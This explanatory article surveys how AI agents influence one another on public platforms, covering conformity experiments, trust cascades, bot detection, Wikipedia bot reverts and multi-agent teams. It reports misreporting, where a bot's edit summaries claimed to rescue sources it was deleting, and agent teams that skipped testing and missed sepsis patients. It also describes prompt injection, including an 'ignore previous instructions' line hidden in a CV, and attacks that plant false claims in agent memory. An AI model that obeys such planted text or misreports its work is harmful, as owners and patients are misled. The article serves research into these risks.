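# When AI Agents Mostly Talk to Other AI Agents on Public Platforms

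## How agents read, post and judge one another

AI agents are programs that use a language model to act online with little supervision. They post in forums, answer comments, vote, edit wikis and review code, and on some public platforms much of what they read now comes from other AI agents. The most extreme case is Moltbook, a forum opened in January 2026 where only agents are meant to post. On GitHub, where programmers share code, AI reviewers comment on changes that other AI agents wrote. These platforms raise questions about persuasion (who changes whose behaviour), trust (how one account's approval leads to the next) and detection (which accounts are bots, and which of them secretly work together). Some of these problems are older than language models. Economists showed in 1992 how sensible people who decide one after another can copy each other into a mistake, and simple bots were already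 undoing each other's edits on Wikipedia in the 2000s.

A language model is an AI system trained on a large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and by itself it produces only text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. When the model writes a command to post a comment or change a file, the surrounding software carries it out. A bot, or bot-run account, is any account that software operates, whether the software follows a few fixed rules or uses a language model. A social bot is a bot that poses as an ordinary user on a social platform.

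By these definitions, an agent that posts openly on Moltbook is a bot but hardly a social bot, since nobody there expects a person. The labels can still be hard to apply. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* pointed out that a reader often can't tell from a single post whether an agent wrote it unaided or with heavy human direction.

### One reading cycle

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on their own computer and connects to a language model. To join the forum, the owner sends the agent a link to a page of instructions. Willison (2026) examined that page at launch in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. It has the agent save several files from the site and add a recurring task, which is to fetch another file from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow its instructions. *Form Without Function*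 (2026) reports that the interval later fell to 30 minutes. That matches the usual default in OpenClaw's documentation for its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent without a user prompt.

When the timer fires, the software assembles the agent's context, meaning all the text the model receives before it writes. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that one representative agent's context held about 25,300 tokens before any post arrived. A general prompt took up 9,600 and tool descriptions another 8,000; the rest included a persona file, the agent's notes and the site's current instructions. The agent then fetches posts and comments, which are added to the context. The model writes a command to reply, vote or post, and the software sends it to the site.

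Agents' instructions set the order in which they do things. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave its test agents a seven-step routine that began with checking notifications and answering comments on their own posts. Dube and colleagues found that Moltbook's own instruction file advised agents to "upvote generously". An upvote on such a site may therefore show only that an agent followed the site's instructions.

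A post of 200 tokens makes up less than 0.8% of this context. Dube and colleagues conclude that the persona files and standing instructions mostly determine what agents write. They may well be right, but the token count alone can't show it, because a single sentence can change what a model writes, even after it has read twenty pages.

By default, agents retain little after each cycle. OpenClaw stores long-term memory in plain text files, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that anything not written to them is lost when the session ends. Even with the files, continuity between sessions was unreliable in that paper's experiments. Dube and colleagues likewise found that an agent doesn't keep the posts it browses in lasting memory unless it deliberately saves them.

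Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, noticed that the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation with the agent. Whatever the agent read on a forum may therefore still be in its context when the owner asks for advice. The researchers built a closed copy of Moltbook, planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references, and then questioned the agents. The claims misled agents up to 61% of the time, routine note-saving carried them into long-term memory up to 91% of the time, and they affected answers in a later, fresh session up to 76% of the time. The researchers tested only one version of OpenClaw, from January 2026. The false claims still affected later sessions when the posts containing them were mixed with harmless ones.

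### Information, example, instruction

The planted posts in that experiment contained claims but no orders, and the agents accepted the claims roughly as a person might believe a confident stranger. The appearance that many accounts agreed influenced the agents most.

Text can also work as an example. A language model continues text in keeping with what came before, so if twenty comments under a post open with a compliment and close with a question, the next comment will probably do the same. An agent can follow this pattern without being convinced of anything. Dube and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like agents learning from each other on Moltbook is this kind of conditioning, which lasts only as long as the text stays in the context.

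Prompt injection is text that someone plants where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow its instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that instruction, although the recruiter only meant it to assess the CV. This form of the attack is called indirect because the attacker never touches the system. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) had already demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other targets in *Not what you've signed up for*.

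The comparison in David C's title explains why the problem has lasted. SQL is a language for querying databases, and careless websites used to let visitors type database commands into form fields. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that the database never executes what a visitor typed. A language model has no separate channels. It receives its owner's request, the site's rules and a stranger's post as one stream of tokens, from which it predicts the next one. Labeling the stranger's post as untrusted helps, as does training models to give such text less weight, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still found no reliable boundary between instructions and data.

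David C therefore recommends limiting the damage, and passes on the rule that a model should have only a party's privileges while it is processing text from that party. An agent reading a public forum could then do only what any stranger may do. Many owners do the opposite. Willison noted that people were connecting OpenClaw to their private email and data. He also noted that Moltbook's agents have standing orders to follow whatever file the site serves, so the arrangement depends on the site's owner never turning malicious or getting hacked.

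Persuasion occurs when another account's message changes what an agent says or does, whether the message worked as information, example or instruction. Two agents that share a model and site instructions may write nearly the same thing without either having read the other, so similar posts are weak evidence of persuasion. The better test is to compare what the agent wrote with what it would have written without the message.

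### Trust cascades

A trust cascade is a run of approvals in which each account relies on earlier approvals instead of checking for itself. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) provides the standard model of how sensible people end up in one.

People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as the result of a quick inspection, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. In this example, each signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the first three people are Ann, Bob and Carol.

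Ann has only her own signal and follows it. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel and leave him undecided, in which case he is assumed to follow his own. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol knows that both had favourable signals. If hers is unfavourable, it cancels one of theirs, which leaves one favourable signal and a 70% chance that adopting is right. So she adopts whatever her own signal is. The next person learns nothing new from her choice and faces the same problem, so everyone after her adopts too.

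Ann and Bob are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 0.42 of cases they split, their choices cancel, and Carol starts afresh as if she were Ann. Adding up all the rounds in which a wrong cascade could begin gives

0.09 + 0.42 × 0.09 + 0.42² × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.155,

or about 16%. By the tenth person the chance that no cascade has started, right or wrong, is down to about 1%.

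The 16% error rate is lower than the 30% rate of someone deciding alone, so following the crowd is rational for each person in the line. But the group could do far better by pooling what its members know. A majority vote among 101 such people, each reporting their own signal, would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times, whereas the cascade discards nearly all of that information.

The result depends on what Bob does when he is undecided. In the 1992 paper he tosses a coin, so his choice reveals less about his signal, and the formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the three decades of work since, treats a Bob who always follows his own signal in this situation as slightly overconfident, and shows that his overconfidence helps everyone behind him. It also shows that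 a small edge in reputation can do harm. If people know that Ann is even slightly more accurate than the rest, Bob and everyone after him copy her immediately, so their choices are only as accurate as hers.

Cascades are also fragile. A long run of approvals may rest on two inspections, so one contrary result that everyone can see is enough to make the next person's own signal affect their decision again, even if that result is no more reliable than a single private signal.

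Votes on a forum and approvals of code resemble the model because later accounts see the verdict but often not the checking behind it. Comments that give evidence are different, since the review shows that the crowd ends up right when everyone can see one another's signals. The model leaves out a worse possibility for AI agents. Everyone in Bikhchandani's model has at least looked for themselves, but an agent that upvotes because the site's instructions favour upvoting has no private signal, so a run of approvals can start without anyone having checked anything.

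### Copies of one model

The model also assumes that the signals are independent, so that Bob's inspection goes wrong for different reasons than Ann's. If both are copies of the same language model, they learned from the same text and will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the chance that both are wrong rises from 9% to 19.5%. Carol therefore gives their agreement too much weight when she counts them as two independent signals.

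A standard formula from statistics gives the size of the discount. If n estimates are equally accurate on average and the errors of every pair correlate at r, then averaging them reduces random error only as much as this many independent estimates would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 agents at r = 0.5 that comes to 100 / 50.5, or about two.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
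|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many agents join. At r = 0.5, going from a hundred agents to a thousand adds almost nothing, while a second opinion from a source with unrelated errors adds a full vote. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes. The value of r can also vary among agents that use the same model. It falls if they look at different evidence or carry out different tests, and someone has to measure it for each kind of task.

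### Base rates

Detection involves telling bots from people and telling independent accounts from coordinated ones, which look independent but serve one operator or one hidden aim. The first task is subject to the base-rate problem. When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people than bots. The problem reverses when most accounts are bots, because many of the accounts the detector clears as human can then be bots it missed.

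If 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 95 bots and 45 people. Only 68% of the flagged accounts are therefore bots. The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag an account, since 855 of the 860 unflagged accounts belong to people.

| | 10% of accounts are bots | 90% of accounts are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 95 | 855 |
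| People flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 99% |
| People passed | 855 | 95 |
| Bots passed | 5 | 45 |
| Share of passed accounts that are people | 99% | 68% |

When 900 of the 1,000 accounts are bots, the figures are reversed. A flag is now almost always correct, but it adds almost no information, since guessing "bot" every time would be right nine times in ten. A pass is less reliable, because 45 of the 140 accounts that get through are bots. Only 68% of the "verified humans" are human. If 99% of accounts are bots, that figure drops to 16% with the same detector and error rates.

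A quoted accuracy of "95%" means little without an estimate of how many of the accounts are bots, and that number is usually what is in dispute. On a forum of self-declared agents, the label "bot" also doesn't show which accounts share an owner, since a hundred bots with one owner would get the same labels as a hundred bots with different owners.

### Wikipedia's bots

Automated accounts were interacting on Wikipedia long before any of them used a language model. Wikipedia's bots are scripts that do repetitive chores, such as fixing links and removing vandalism, from accounts labelled as bots. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied how these bots interacted in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010, using reverts as its measure. A revert is an edit that undoes someone else's by restoring an earlier version of the page.

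Over the ten years, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts make up a smaller share of their edits. But reverts between bots went back and forth more evenly than those between people, sometimes for years. The researchers described this as fighting between bots built to help, which kept undoing each other's edits because nobody coordinated their owners. Most of the fighting involved bots that maintained links between language editions.

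Geiger and Halfaker, both long-time Wikipedia editors, didn't recognise this picture of bots in conflict. Their 2017 paper, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, opens with Addbot, which removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Wikipedia had just moved its links between languages into a central database, which made the old links redundant, and Addbot's owner had asked for and received permission to remove them. A simple count of reverts would make this cleanup look like a large-scale conflict.

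Two bots running the same code supposedly fought over the page on Japan–United States relations. A human editor renamed the article, adding spaces around the dash, and Xqbot updated an old title to redirect to the new one. Later that year, another human removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the same old title. That edit restored the earlier version of the old title's page, so it counts as a revert.

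Geiger and Halfaker then counted 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions. Of these, 93.9% were not followed by a revert in return on the same article, and the median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days. Link maintenance like that done by Addbot and Xqbot accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Only 3.5% were fights they had identified, cases they couldn't classify, or edits whose summary contained the word "revert".

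Tsvetkova and colleagues found bots reverting each other back and forth, while Geiger and Halfaker found almost none of this, probably largely because they counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, where two link-fixers will eventually undo each other's work on different pages. Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on the same article, which is closer to what people mean by a fight. Their reading is more convincing because they also checked what the edits were for.

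Some of the fights were real. For two and a half years, Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening, until someone noticed and the owner of one of the bots fixed it. In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 41 times on a single article in four days, and 396 times in all. CyberBot II was supposed to rescue dead references by adding archived copies, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing part and CyberBot II deleted it again, each time reporting in its edit summary that it had rescued a source.

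## Experiments: do language models give way to other language models?

Wikipedia bots followed fixed rules until their owners changed them, so one bot could not persuade another to drop an edit. A language model can change its answer after reading another model's, and researchers have measured how often this happens. Most of their experiments adapt a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. People repeated the actors' answer about 32% of the time.

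In the versions for language models, the researchers usually write the answers of the other participants ("peers") themselves, label them as peers' answers and collect a single reply. They can then cleanly compare how the same model answers the same question with and without peers. This setup is very different from an open platform like Moltbook, where an agent chooses what to read, threads drift off topic, and nobody lines up several answers to one question. The experiments therefore show how a peer's message can affect a model, but not how often this happens in a public forum.

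### Wrong majorities

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which need some reasoning. Each model answered alone, then again after six peers had all given the same wrong answer. The largest models from five families changed an average of 23.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The figure was 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. Small models could do far worse, with Qwen2 7B losing 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2 72B.

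The peers' earlier answers also affected the results. When the peers had answered earlier questions correctly and then agreed on a wrong answer, the five large models lost 31.3% of their correct answers. When the peers had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer, the models lost 47.2%. Weng and colleagues count both as conformity, but a model is hardly conforming when it drops a right answer because peers who were wrong before now share it.

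BenchForm counts any new wrong answer, so it may include answers that changed only because the prompt did. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) checked whether models switched to the particular answer their peers had named. It tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), GPQA (multiple-choice questions on difficult science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options). The table shows the share of correct answers that models abandoned for their peers' wrong answer.

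| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sounded certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When four peers gave only their answer, models that abandoned their own answer switched to the peers' answer 84% to 89% of the time. A general sensitivity to prompts wouldn't explain this. Some of the abandoned answers must have been lucky guesses. But even when a model had already kept its answer against one wrong peer, four peers overturned it 14.7% of the time on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

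Peers were less persuasive when they sounded certain. This is in slight tension with *Herd Behavior* (2025), which found that whether agents follow the group depends mainly on how confident they are compared with how confident their peers seem. Perhaps merely claiming certainty does little to make a peer seem more confident. Among the 23 models, those with higher MMLU accuracy tended to switch less often when peers were wrong (a correlation of −0.64), while size made no difference. Peers were most persuasive where a model had nothing to check an answer against, as with dates and numbers.

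*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each multiple-choice question asked the model to fill the blank in one of ten sentences, such as one about a plain-looking soup that turned out to be surprisingly ____. The researchers first asked each model every question 100 times alone. They then asked it another 100 times for each group size, after listing one, two, five or ten participants who had all picked the word the model had chosen less often when alone.

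If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, ten participants raised its share by 49 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One participant raised the share by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten added fewer than three points. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a clearly different meaning.

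These figures don't show whether conformity has shrunk since BenchForm, because BenchForm measured lost correct answers, not choices between acceptable words. Current models clearly still follow peers when several answers are acceptable. The zero for words with different meanings, and the link between accuracy and resistance in the open-weight models, suggest that better models are less easily swayed on things they know. If so, peers would have the most influence on matters of taste and judgement, and on facts a model is unsure of.

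### When following the majority is right

In the tests with right and wrong answers, switching to the peers' answer looks like a failure because the researchers picked questions on which the model was right and the peers were wrong. The model didn't have that information. Whether it should switch depends on how reliable the peers are and whether they reached their answers independently.

Suppose an agent gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and answers "yes" to the next one. Four peers, who are each right 70% of the time, answer "no". If all five make their mistakes independently, the two possibilities have these weights:

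"yes" is correct: 0.8 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.0065

"no" is correct: 0.2 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.0480

The chance that "no" is correct is 0.0480 / (0.0480 + 0.0065), or about 88%, so the agent should switch even though it is more accurate than any of its peers.

If one peer worked out the answer and the other three copied it, as in a trust cascade, the four messages provide only as much evidence as one. The weights become 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for "no", so the chance that "no" is correct is only 37%. Switching is now a mistake, although the agent has read the same four messages.

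An agent that can't tell these situations apart can only become more stubborn or more compliant in general. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong alone accepted the right answer from unanimous peers. It did so 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 94.3% on SimpleQA. All five prompts they tried as protection against wrong majorities made the models less willing to accept correct advice. The most protective prompt, which told the model to reflect on its answer, preserved 7.9 points of correct answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 points of corrections.

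Reasoning step by step before answering worked better, at least in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, it raised models' resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and their acceptance of correct ones by 9.6. It changed neither by much in subjects that depend on recall.

A record of who has been right before can help as well. In one test in *BaRe-Mem* (2026), the model Phi-4 answered 63.4% of questions correctly by itself and 65.8% after reading advice with nothing misleading in it. Its accuracy fell to 62.4% when a quarter of the advice was misleading and to 48.3% when all of it was. With a running estimate of the advisers' reliability, Phi-4 still scored 65.0% when all the advice was misleading, and it consulted the advisers on only 18% of questions. But building such an estimate requires finding out afterwards who was right, which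 rarely happens in a forum thread.

### Evidence, pattern or instruction

A model may switch to its peers' answer because it treats that answer as evidence, continues a pattern in its context, or obeys text that it reads as an instruction. The rate of switching alone can't distinguish these causes. To separate them, an experiment has to keep the wrong answer fixed, include a condition without peers, and change one feature of the peers' text at a time.

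| Change to the peers' text | If the model uses it as evidence | If it continues a pattern | If it obeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arguments or a better record | More switching | Little change | Little change |
| The same words, shown as the model's own earlier replies | No reason to switch more | More switching | Little change |
| A claim reworded as an order | No reason to switch more | Little change | More switching |

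Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, varied the first two features. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and with high confidence when alone. Three other models wrote arguments for the same wrong answer, in one version persuasive and in another deliberately close to nonsense. The researchers then placed these arguments in the user's message, in the model's own earlier replies, or in the output of a tool. The model switched to a wrong answer this often:

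| Where the arguments appeared | Persuasive | Near nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| Model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| Tool output | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The quality of the arguments made a large difference when they were in the user's message, which is consistent with the model using them as evidence. Among the model's own replies, nonsense worked almost as well as persuasion, which is consistent with the model continuing a pattern. The finding about tool results matters for public platforms because an agent usually receives forum posts through a tool. However, it comes from one small model, and the prompt's ending forced the model to choose a letter immediately, so an agent with time to reason may do much better.

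Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the test on base models, which have learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model switched at least as often as the instruction-trained version, so the switching doesn't depend on training in obedience. Adding a closing sentence that said all three perspectives agreed also raised switching from 35.8% to 81.0%, although the arguments already made that agreement clear.

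*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) split each peer's message into its answer and its reasoning and found that the reasoning had most of the influence. The apparent author also mattered. Relabelling a peer's response as the model's own previous one, without changing the wording, shifted the model's preference by 0.75 to 1.30 logits (units of log-odds), which multiplied the odds by about 2.1 to 3.7.

Uninformative labels can also affect how often models give way. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the wrong answers of seven peers on nine kinds of task. When the peers were unlabelled, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4% for peers in the same group and 4.2% for peers in "Group Green". Group colour has no bearing on accuracy, so these models weren't simply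 weighing evidence. The rate was 17.4% for peers labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% for peers labelled as human, and the latter was not statistically different from the rate for unlabelled peers. Step-by-step reasoning cut the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) provides similar evidence. Five of the six models it tested conformed more when the scenario included an evaluation, even though the evaluation gave them no new information about the choice.

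In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The results for language models conflict. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the majority's own group had no effect, and that one from the other group pushed the model further towards its own group's wrong majority. Hussain and Nielbo found a moderate benefit. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a much larger one, a drop of 54 to 73 points, when the dissenter argued for the correct answer. The arguments may account for much of this difference, since an answer letter alone gives a model little information.

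A model that adopts its peers' answer may still retain the information behind its own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact and read the models' internal activity for traces of that fact. Agents that gave in to the majority still represented the fact behind their original answer, so that answer might well return once the peers' messages have left the context.

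### Planted falsehoods

Conformity experiments show an agent a finished set of answers, while other experiments put a falsehood into one agent and let it talk with the others. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) set up group chats in which five agents discussed a given fact for three rounds. They had altered one agent's internal parameters so that it would give a false answer, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. They had also trained it to back its claims with evidence, but they did not prompt it to mislead anyone.

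After the chat, the other four agents gave the false answer 38% to 51% of the time on one set of facts and 22% to 43% on another, depending on the model. Agents that hadn't taken part in a chat never gave it. In a separate test, Vicuna 7B accepted 48% of false claims given without a justification and 87% of those given with a made-up one. All three models in the study had only seven or eight billion parameters and were weak even for 2024.

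*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used three larger open-weight models and a better comparison. Three agents debated a question after one, two or all of them had read a false passage. None was meant to deceive the others. As a control, the researchers took the majority of three separate answers from the same model, with the passage shown before the same number of answers as there were exposed agents in the debate. This control shows what would have happened without discussion.

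When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than this silent vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate. Debate had looked robust to a single misinformed agent only because the other two outnumbered it. When two or all three agents had read the falsehood, debate often improved accuracy, by up to 24 points when the agents decided by vote.

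Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. Its answer spread because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Adding one sentence to warn that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents decided by vote, and did no measurable harm when the information was true. A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. Becker and colleagues used only passages in the debates that two of the three tested models, acting as judges, had confirmed as misleading, so an average falsehood would do less damage.

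In 2024, results from Ju and colleagues suggested that one well-prepared agent could sway a group. The evidence has since shifted somewhat. In newer experiments, the number of agents that have read the falsehood matters more than how persuasive any one agent is. On a public platform, hundreds of agents may read the same post, so that number could be high without any agent persuading another.

### A taste for model-written text

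Agents on a platform also choose what to upvote, quote or recommend. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues showed models two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which to choose. A larger version, published in *PNAS* in 2025, covered 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five models both write the descriptions and choose between them. The five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

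The gap was smaller for research papers. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 preferred its own abstracts in 77% of comparisons and human judges preferred them in 60%, so the models' preference may be partly because those abstracts were better. The human judges in that version were research assistants, not actual shoppers. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the preference may be larger or smaller in current ones.

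A narrower question is whether a model favours its own text over that of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) called this self-preference and distinguished it from self-recognition, the ability to recognise one's own text. Its experiments on summaries linked the two. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the *PNAS* data, comparing how each model judged its own text with how the other four judged it. The comparison adjusted for how popular each model's text was and how often each model chose model-written text in general.

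The average bonus for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Any real bonus in these data is therefore small compared with the gap on GPT-4's product descriptions, which models chose 41 to 59 points more often than people did. The models preferred model-written text but didn't noticeably favour their own. If that holds on a forum, a mixture of models from different companies would still favour agents' posts over people's. The order of the options also had a large influence. Models chose the first-listed option from 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the text.

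Some self-preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models' verdicts with known correct answers and found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly on tasks that the judging model had itself got wrong, and it was more pronounced in stronger models when they did err. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

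### Teams that stop checking

Agents can also fail together without any of them changing another's mind. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. It covered five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% goal meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

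With all five models, the teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models didn't reliably have smaller gaps, and a small gap on one task didn't predict a small gap on the other.

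The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the program when they did notice. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. Among runs that matched on testing, noticing and attempted repair, the difference was only 4 points.

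That is good evidence, though not conclusive. The comparison is statistical, and the Claude model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, although it had to quote the transcript for every label. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Some of the neglect was also obedience, since the manager had given each programmer one module and they kept to it.

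Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't either, though it helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat on the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better but unevenly. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It raised the share of cases caught on the sepsis task by 32 points over the ordinary team, but left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points short of the single agent on the news task.

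Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made harmless requests while others wanted things such as evading sanctions. Another Claude model rated proposals from teams running on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than those from a single agent. When these teams had an independent ethics lead, who was outside the chain of delegation and had authority over the whole team, they scored better than the single agent.

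## Simulated populations: conventions, camps and coordinated accounts

Most conformity experiments measure one reply from one model. On a platform, other agents read and respond to each reply, so a small tendency to conform can grow over thousands of exchanges. To study this, researchers build simulated populations in which a language model plays every user. These simulations are much simpler than a real forum, but researchers can rerun them with a single rule changed.

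### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group settles on a shared word when nobody is in charge. After other researchers had run it with human volunteers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025.

On each turn, the software picks two of 24 agents at random. Both receive the same list of letters, shuffled separately for each agent, and choose one without seeing the other's choice. A match earns each agent 100 points and a mismatch costs each of them 50. The prompt lists the agent's choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five turns. It describes a game between two players and doesn't mention the other 22 agents. Agents earn no points for agreement across the whole group.

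With ten letters to choose from, most early turns fail. Agents keep their letter after a success and usually switch to their partner's after a failure. A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, so more agents keep it, until the whole population uses it. This happened with all four models in the study, which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, 3 and 3.1. In a further test with Llama 3, even 200 agents agreed on one letter.

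In the simplest version, with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 settled on M as the convention in all 40 runs. No letter is better than another, so each should win about equally often over many runs. The agents also had no measurable preference on their first turn, when they chose M 50.8% of the time.

The researchers traced this bias to the third turn. After one turn, agents that had matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time and agents that had failed switched 97.3% of the time, so the two letters stayed about even. By the third turn, some agents had started with one letter, failed, switched to the other and failed again. Those that had started with M went back to it 84.8% of the time, while those that had started with Q went back to it only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%, and nearly four-fifths of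 the excess over 50% came from this difference. From then on, agents met partners choosing M more often, matched on it more often and kept it.

Testing each agent before the game would have revealed none of this. M also won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it won 26 of 40, which could be chance. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) later found that interaction can also amplify or override agents' individual preferences, and that the effect depends on group size and the model.

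### Committed minorities

Once a population had settled on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues made some of its agents always choose the other letter. They then looked for the smallest number of these committed agents needed to make the rest switch.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
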